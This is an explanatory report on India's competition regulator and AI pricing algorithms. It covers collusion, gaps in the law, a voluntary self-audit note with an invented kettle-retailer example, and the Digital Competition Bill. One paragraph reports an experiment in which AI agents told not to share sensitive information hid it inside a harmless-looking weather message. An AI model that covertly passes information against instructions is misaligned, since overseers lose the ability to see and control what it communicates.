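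The CCI closed the case. It found no communication between the airlines, whose market shares had varied considerably, and it emphasised that staff had the final say on fares. It also set out a general rule that parallel conduct breaks the Act only if it results from exchanged information or other collusive conduct, rather than from firms adapting independently to the market.

Investigators examined price bands for only 36 flights, covering one morning flight per airline on each of four routes, on three dates, for three airlines. The fares also dated from 2012 to 2014. The decision therefore offers little guidance on modern software that sets prices without human approval. When the CCI closed a second airline case later in 2021, it warned, according to SCC Online, that algorithms could make collusion easier to achieve and sustain without any formal agreement or human interaction.

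The Competition Commission of India (CCI) does not always need direct proof of an agreement. In November 2015 it found that Jet Airways, IndiGo and SpiceJet had colluded on fuel surcharges for cargo, although its investigators had reported no proof. An appeal tribunal sent the case back, and the CCI reached the same conclusion in 2018. Parallel prices can therefore help prove a cartel, but the CCI still has to infer an understanding between the firms.

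### Where the gap lies

The table applies the definition in the Act and the CCI's decisions to the four kinds of algorithm.

| Kind of algorithm | Must people agree for prices to rise? | What section 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Yes | The agreement that the software helps to enforce, but not the collection of public prices |
| Parallel (hub-and-spoke) | No | Competitors that coordinate through a shared supplier, and the supplier itself, but probably not firms that buy the same software independently |
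| Signalling | No | Signals that form part of an understanding, but not independent responses to public prices |
| Self-learning | No | Probably nothing, unless there is evidence of an understanding between the firms |

A lawyer could argue that firms act "in concert" if they knowingly leave pricing to programs that have learned to avoid competition. That argument is difficult to make because the CCI insists on a meeting of minds. There is also good reason not to prohibit all parallel pricing, since firms have to watch their rivals' prices to compete, and a ban on responding to them would be almost impossible to obey.

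Section 4 applies only to a single dominant firm or corporate group, and the CCI held in the ride-hailing case that Indian law does not recognise collective dominance. Three independent companies whose programs keep prices high could therefore fall outside both sections. The CMA can sometimes remedy coordination through a market investigation without proving that firms reached an understanding, but the CCI cannot impose remedies through its market studies.

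AI agents could also exchange information without their firms' knowledge. The CMA describes an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Under Indian law, an exchange of information between competitors can be evidence of collusion, but none of the Indian decisions discussed here deals with an exchange that the firms did not know about.

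### Conduct by one firm

A single firm can also use algorithms to harm competition. One method is self-preferencing, where a firm with market power favours its own products on a service it controls. A shopping platform could rank its own goods above better offers from other sellers. A cloud provider could steer startups towards its own models and data. This steering would matter particularly in India because the same few companies lead several layers of the AI supply chain.

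AI could also make predatory pricing cheaper. Suppose a product costs ₹100 to supply and a firm has 100 customers, 10 of whom might switch to a new rival. Cutting the price to ₹80 for everyone would lose the firm ₹2,000. If an algorithm can identify the 10 likely switchers, the firm can offer the low price only to them and lose ₹200. If the other 90 customers pay ₹120, the average price is ₹116, well above cost, so the CCI would miss the below-cost sales if it looked only at the average. The firm might also have a defence, because section 4 exempts prices adopted to meet the competition.

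The study suggests that algorithms could sell products together in bundles, offering expensive bundles to customers who care little about price and discounted ones to those who care more. Cloud companies could also bundle their own AI models with computing, which would make it harder for independent developers to compete. Indian law can reach some bundling even when the seller is not dominant. Section 3(4) covers agreements that force a buyer to take a second product, if they cause or are likely to cause an appreciable adverse effect on competition. Since 2023, however, it has excluded agreements with end consumers.

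Personalised pricing can help or harm customers. Suppose a product costs ₹20 to make, and one customer would pay ₹100 for it and another ₹50. A seller limited to one price would earn most by charging ₹100, and the second customer would go without. With personalised prices, both could buy. But if the second customer would pay ₹70, the best single price would be ₹70, and both would buy anyway. Personalised pricing would then mainly let the seller charge the first customer up to ₹30 more.

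The study adds that targeted discounts can help a new firm win customers who would otherwise find switching too expensive, but that personalised pricing is riskier where competition is weak. Personalised prices may also reduce trust and make offers harder to compare, particularly if customers don't know that others are paying less.

Section 4 prohibits unfair or discriminatory prices only when a dominant firm imposes them. A firm is dominant if it is strong enough to operate independently of competitive forces, or to affect competitors, consumers or the market in its favour. The usual reason for this condition is that customers of a weaker firm can go elsewhere, but that protection is less reliable when prices are personalised and hard to compare. In the ride-hailing case, Agrawal also alleged that Ola and Uber charged riders according to their willingness to pay. The CCI rejected the claim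 for lack of evidence, and noted that Agrawal had not alleged that either company was dominant.

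## What does it ask of firms and the state, and what has been done?

The CCI asks firms to check their own AI systems for competition problems and the government to widen access to computing and data. It also set tasks for itself, and by December 2026 the best documented of these were conferences and workshops. A separate question is whether India needs a Digital Competition Bill, which would place duties on the largest digital companies in advance.

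### What a self-audit involves

The guidance note in Annexure I is a template for a self-audit, in which a firm reviews whether its AI systems could break competition law. It is for firms that develop, deploy or use AI that could affect competition. The Competition Commission of India suggests matching the depth of the audit to the system's likely effect on the market, so a shop whose only AI is a chatbot that answers delivery questions would have little to review.

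The note has six components: governance, algorithm design, testing, monitoring, transparency and compliance integration. Under governance, the firm rates the risk of each AI system and puts specific people in charge of competition compliance. Senior managers oversee the riskiest systems, and any system that could affect the market needs approval. Compliance integration connects this work to the firm's existing compliance programme. Lawyers take part in reviews, and programmers learn the basics of competition law.

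At the design stage, the firm records what the algorithm is supposed to achieve, what data it learns from, how it uses information about competitors and why the designers made their main choices. The firm then tests the system in a range of simulated market conditions, including extreme ones, to look for collusion or bias. It also needs a procedure for checking later updates.

Once the system is in use, the firm should log the system's decisions and set in advance which events trigger a human review. It also needs a quick way to change or suspend the system. For transparency, staff should be able to explain the system's key functions, and outsiders should have a way to report concerns.

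A team of technical, legal and business staff carries out the audit. It maps the firm's AI systems, ranks them by risk and examines the riskiest in detail, including by reading code and interviewing developers and users. It then fixes any problems, checks that the fixes worked and plans the next review.

The note ends with a checklist of 45 questions, 13 of them about competition risks, such as whether the algorithm uses rivals' prices, responds immediately when a rival changes its price, or favours affiliated products. The answers are hard to score because "yes" is a warning sign for nine of the 13 questions and reassuring for the other four, and the CCI does not explain how many warnings should lead a firm to change its system. One question is whether pricing aligns with "competitive fairness", a term the CCI does not define.

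### A worked example

In an invented example, an online retailer of kitchen appliances buys a repricing tool, which automatically changes prices as the market changes. Three of its rivals already use the same tool. One of the retailer's kettles costs it ₹1,000 and normally sells for ₹1,200.

| Component | What the retailer checks | Finding that should make it change the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who approves the tool, watches its prices and can switch it off | Nobody at the retailer can override it |
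| Algorithm design | What data and goals the supplier gave the tool | It uses rivals' confidential sales data or planned prices, or aims to raise the profits of all its users together |
| Testing | How it behaves in a simulated market with copies of itself | The copies keep prices high and punish any seller that cuts them |
| Monitoring | Why the tool changed each live price | It keeps following rivals' price rises when costs and demand have not changed |
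| Transparency | Whether staff can explain prices and outsiders can complain | Neither the retailer nor the supplier can explain a large increase |
| Compliance integration | What the contract and the supplier's sales material promise | The supplier promises that its customers will not undercut each other |

Suppose four copies of the tool raise the kettle's price to ₹1,400 in the simulation. The retailer then makes one copy cut its price to ₹1,300. The other three cut theirs to ₹1,100 for several days, then all four gradually return to ₹1,400. This resembles the punishment Calvano and colleagues found in their experiment.

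The retailer could also run the tool without data on rivals' prices. If the tool still set a price of about ₹1,400, the old price might have been too low. If the price fell back to about ₹1,200, the higher price probably depended on how the tool responded to rivals' prices.

To fix the problem, the retailer could stop the tool from following rivals' price rises, or have a person approve large increases, and then repeat the test. If the supplier refused to make the changes, the retailer would have to stop using the tool. A promise that customers won't undercut each other is more serious because it could be evidence of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, so the retailer would need legal advice as well as different settings.

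The retailer does not know how its rivals have set up the tool, so its simulation could be misleading. The supplier is better placed to run this test. The guidance note also covers developers, but it does not require them to share their results.

### What to tell customers and business partners

The CCI also encourages firms that use AI in decisions to tell the people affected that they use it, what they use it for and, in general terms, which main factors influence the result. Firms should give this information in plain language and update it periodically. The appliance retailer could tell shoppers that software adjusts its prices according to stock, demand and competitors' prices. A marketplace could tell its sellers which factors determine their position in search results.

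Firms do not have to reveal their algorithms, trade secrets or details that could make collusion easier. This exception is sensible because a retailer that published its exact pricing rule would help rivals predict how it would respond to a price rise. But the disclosure advice does little about personalised pricing. A shop could follow it by saying that it uses customer data to set prices, without telling a particular customer that others are paying less.

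### The note's legal weight

The guidance note is voluntary. The CCI "urges" firms to audit themselves, and a closing disclaimer describes the note as guidance rather than legal advice. Some press accounts have overstated its force. Pandit, in *Artificial Intelligence under scrutiny*, wrote that the CCI's proposal "requires" regular reviews. Outlook Business' *Why India's Antitrust Agency Has Its Eyes On AI* used "mandates" in a summary that also described the guidance as not legally binding.

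In March 2026 the CCI's chairperson, Ravneet Kaur, told a conference that the CCI had issued a guidance note as "an initial step". Lokmat Times' *CCI issues guidance note advising enterprises to conduct self-audits on AI tools* reported the note as news, but Kaur's description fits Annexure I, which had been public since October 2025. The CCI does not appear to have issued a separate or revised version.

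The law firm AZB & Partners writes in *India*, its 2026 guide to enforcement, that the CCI is unlikely to intervene against firms that can show they meet the checklist, but the CCI has not promised this. It will examine any alleged violation case by case under the Competition Act, so an audit does not protect a firm whose conduct is illegal.

The CCI also does not offer lower fines in return for an audit. A firm that wanted credit for one would have to argue for it under the CCI's separate Monetary Penalty Guidelines from 2024.

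An audit could still help indirectly, because Section 46 of the Act lets the CCI reduce the fine of a cartel member that makes a full disclosure, and a firm that discovers a cartel early has more time to confess. A firm under investigation for abuse of dominance can offer commitments to change its conduct, though this option does not cover cartels. In August 2026 the CCI extended the deadline for such offers from 45 to 60 days, according to Prokerala's *CCI notifies new rules for commitment applications in antitrust cases* (2026).

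### Are self-audits worth doing?

The main argument for early audits is that pricing software can repeat a mistake across thousands of products before anyone notices. Changing a setting before launch is usually much cheaper than defending against an investigation. The CCI also cannot inspect every algorithm in India, but many firms have access to the code, data and engineers an inspection would need.

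The full procedure would be expensive for a small firm. A shop with ten employees that rents its pricing tool may have no lawyer on staff and no access to the code. The CCI accepts lighter audits of systems that have little effect on competition, but its note does not include a shorter checklist for small firms.

Audit records could also be used against the firm that made them. The CCI wants them to be "readily accessible for review, if required" and doesn't promise to keep them out of a later case. If the retailer recorded that its tool punished price cuts and then kept using it, the CCI could cite the record as evidence that the retailer knew. A cautious manager might therefore prefer not to investigate, but AZB & Partners expect the CCI not to accept ignorance of an AI system's behaviour as a defence. Good records would also help a firm that fixed the problems it found.

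Another weakness is that firms do not have to hire an independent auditor, publish their audit results or send them to the CCI. Outlook Business reported that the CCI had proposed "pilot model-audits", but neither chapter 6 nor the guidance note includes them. Startups went further, suggesting to MDI that India create an AI regulator with procedures for third-party validation.

The lack of a check on self-audits matters most when a firm profits from the problem. In the invented example, raising the kettle's price from ₹1,200 to ₹1,400 doubles the retailer's margin on each sale. Indian law probably does not cover software that learned to do this without any understanding between the firms, so a retailer that corrected the software would give up profits it could legally keep. Self-audits are therefore more likely to prevent accidental violations than to make up for this gap in the law.

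### What the CCI has done since

The CCI promised a conference on "AI and Regulatory Issues", followed by workshops on "AI and Competition Compliance". On 19 December 2025 it held a workshop with Nasscom in New Delhi, according to a press release on TaxTMI. The sessions dealt with regulatory coordination, AI markets and compliance, and included a presentation of the market study. The workshop covered the subjects of both promised events, though under a different title.

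The CCI held another event on competition regulation and AI on 11 February 2026. A photograph from the CCI (2026) shows one of its members chairing a session on AI at its annual economics conference on 16 March.

The CCI also said it would develop expertise in AI and data science and set up a think tank of academics, technologists and policy experts. It planned to explore formal agreements for working with other Indian regulators, which the 2023 amendment to the Act allows. It is unclear how far these plans have progressed.

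Officials responsible for consumer affairs and information technology took part in the December workshop. Kaur used the event to call for more coordination between regulators and cited the CCI's scrutiny of WhatsApp as an example of overlap with data protection, according to Board Stewardship's *CCI Chair Ravneet Kaur Flags AI-Driven Market Concerns, Urges Inter-Regulatory Action*. The press release mentions no formal agreement.

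The CCI said it would continue to use cooperation agreements with other competition authorities and take part in forums such as the OECD. It set no dates or targets for this work, which makes progress hard to measure.

The CCI's capacity to decide cases was also in doubt in 2026. A think tank could advise it on algorithms, but only CCI members can rule on cases. Business Standard's *CCI faces quorum crunch as MCA moves to fill two member vacancies* (2026) reported in August that the CCI could be left with only two members, which might disrupt antitrust proceedings.

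In March 2026, Kaur said that the CCI was prepared to act against anti-competitive practices in AI, according to Lokmat Times' *CCI may step in if AI leads to anti-competitive practices* (2026). On 7 September, Kaur warned law students in Goa that AI could amplify practices such as self-preferencing, discriminatory pricing and tying (making customers take one product to get another). Rediff's *CCI Chairperson Flags AI Risks In Digital Markets* (2026) reported that the CCI had done its study to understand emerging issues and avoid intervening immediately. Earlier in the year, AZB & Partners wrote that it knew of no active enforcement on AI.

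In July, Business Today's *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* (2026) reported that the CCI was also considering a wider study of digital markets.

### What it asked of the government

The CCI cannot order ministries to spend money, so it could only make recommendations about barriers to entry. It recommended that the government keep expanding national computing infrastructure and make it accessible to startups, smaller firms and researchers. It also recommended collections of high-quality non-personal data, training in AI skills, and open-source tools that let developers move models between platforms.

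The IndiaAI Mission was already doing much of this. The CCI mostly asked the government to continue existing policies, so new capacity would not be good evidence that the study had influenced those policies. Chapter 6 identifies lock-in as a problem but recommends no limits on cloud companies' egress fees.

### The Digital Competition Bill

The Digital Competition Bill would create ex ante rules, which place duties on large firms in advance rather than penalising them after a violation is proved. A government committee published a draft in 2024 that would let the CCI designate very large companies as "Systemically Significant Digital Enterprises" in nine services, including search engines, operating systems and cloud services. Those companies would face limits on self-preferencing, tying and the use of data. AI models are not on the list, although the committee wanted the Bill to be flexible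 enough to deal with developments in AI.

The government has moved slowly on the Digital Competition Bill. In March 2025 a minister said it was "not in a big rush", according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Introduce Digital Competition Bill in Next Fiscal*. In August it told Parliament in a written answer, available on TaxGuru, that it needed more market studies before going ahead. In November the Ministry of Corporate Affairs began looking for an agency to study which companies the rules should cover, according to Surabhi (2025) in *MCA plans market study on thresholds for Big Tech companies*. The ministry's study also went to MDI, as Coniglio (2026) confirms in *Comments to Management Development Institute*.

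*India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a briefing from the American technology trade group CCIA, gives some of the thresholds under discussion. A crore is 10 million.

| Measure of size in India | 2024 draft | Range under review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | ₹4,000 crore | ₹5,000 crore to ₹50,000 crore |
| Value of goods sold through the platform | ₹16,000 crore | ₹16,000 crore to ₹100,000 crore |
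| End users | 10 million | 10 million to 500 million |

CCIA objects that higher thresholds would shield Indian platforms such as Flipkart and Swiggy and cover mainly American companies. It has an interest in opposing the Bill, but it cites Indian press reports that officials want to leave out most domestic firms. Higher thresholds would also address an earlier criticism that the 2024 draft could cover Indian startups. In August 2026, CCIA expected MDI to finish around October and thought a new draft could appear as early as December 2026, or in the February 2027 parliamentary session.

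### Is existing law enough?

AI platform companies told MDI that existing competition law, applied case by case, was well equipped to deal with AI. CCIA similarly argues that the CCI can already act against abuse of dominance when it has evidence of harm. It adds that practices such as tying can sometimes lower costs or improve security, so a general ban would prevent beneficial cases too. CCIA also argues that size is a poor measure of market power, since a large firm may face strong rivals and a smaller one may dominate its market.

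The committee that drafted the Bill wanted the CCI to be able to intervene before harm occurred, which is difficult under current law. In March 2025 an appeal tribunal upheld a finding that Google had abused its dominance through its app-store billing rules, but removed several remedies aimed at future conduct. According to AZB & Partners, the tribunal held that Indian law requires proof of past violations and does not allow pre-emptive regulation of "gatekeepers". Investigations can also be slow. The one into Google's television software lasted five years, and a startup that depended on a dominant supplier might not survive that long.

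AZB & Partners count 99 cases on digital markets before the CCI between 2014 and 2024. The CCI dismissed 64 of them, perhaps because many complaints were weak or because harm was too hard to prove.

Indian companies are divided. Zomato, Swiggy and Oyo opposed the 2024 draft because they feared higher costs and less innovation. The founders of the matchmaking services Bharat Matrimony and Truly Madly have called for rules on large platforms, according to India Gazette's *New Data Shows Big Tech Lock-In Is Limiting Consumer Choice*. They were commenting on a survey of 500 urban internet users that a group of Indian companies had commissioned. Both services depend on app stores, so their founders would probably benefit from such rules.

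In chapter 6, the CCI takes no position on the Bill. For AI, the Bill would be most useful against a company that controls an important input. It could, for example, stop a designated cloud provider from favouring its own AI models, whether or not the provider had audited itself. It would not help with the four appliance retailers in the invented example, which are too small for the CCI to designate. Covering them would probably require amending section 3 of the Competition Act, which the CCI does not propose.
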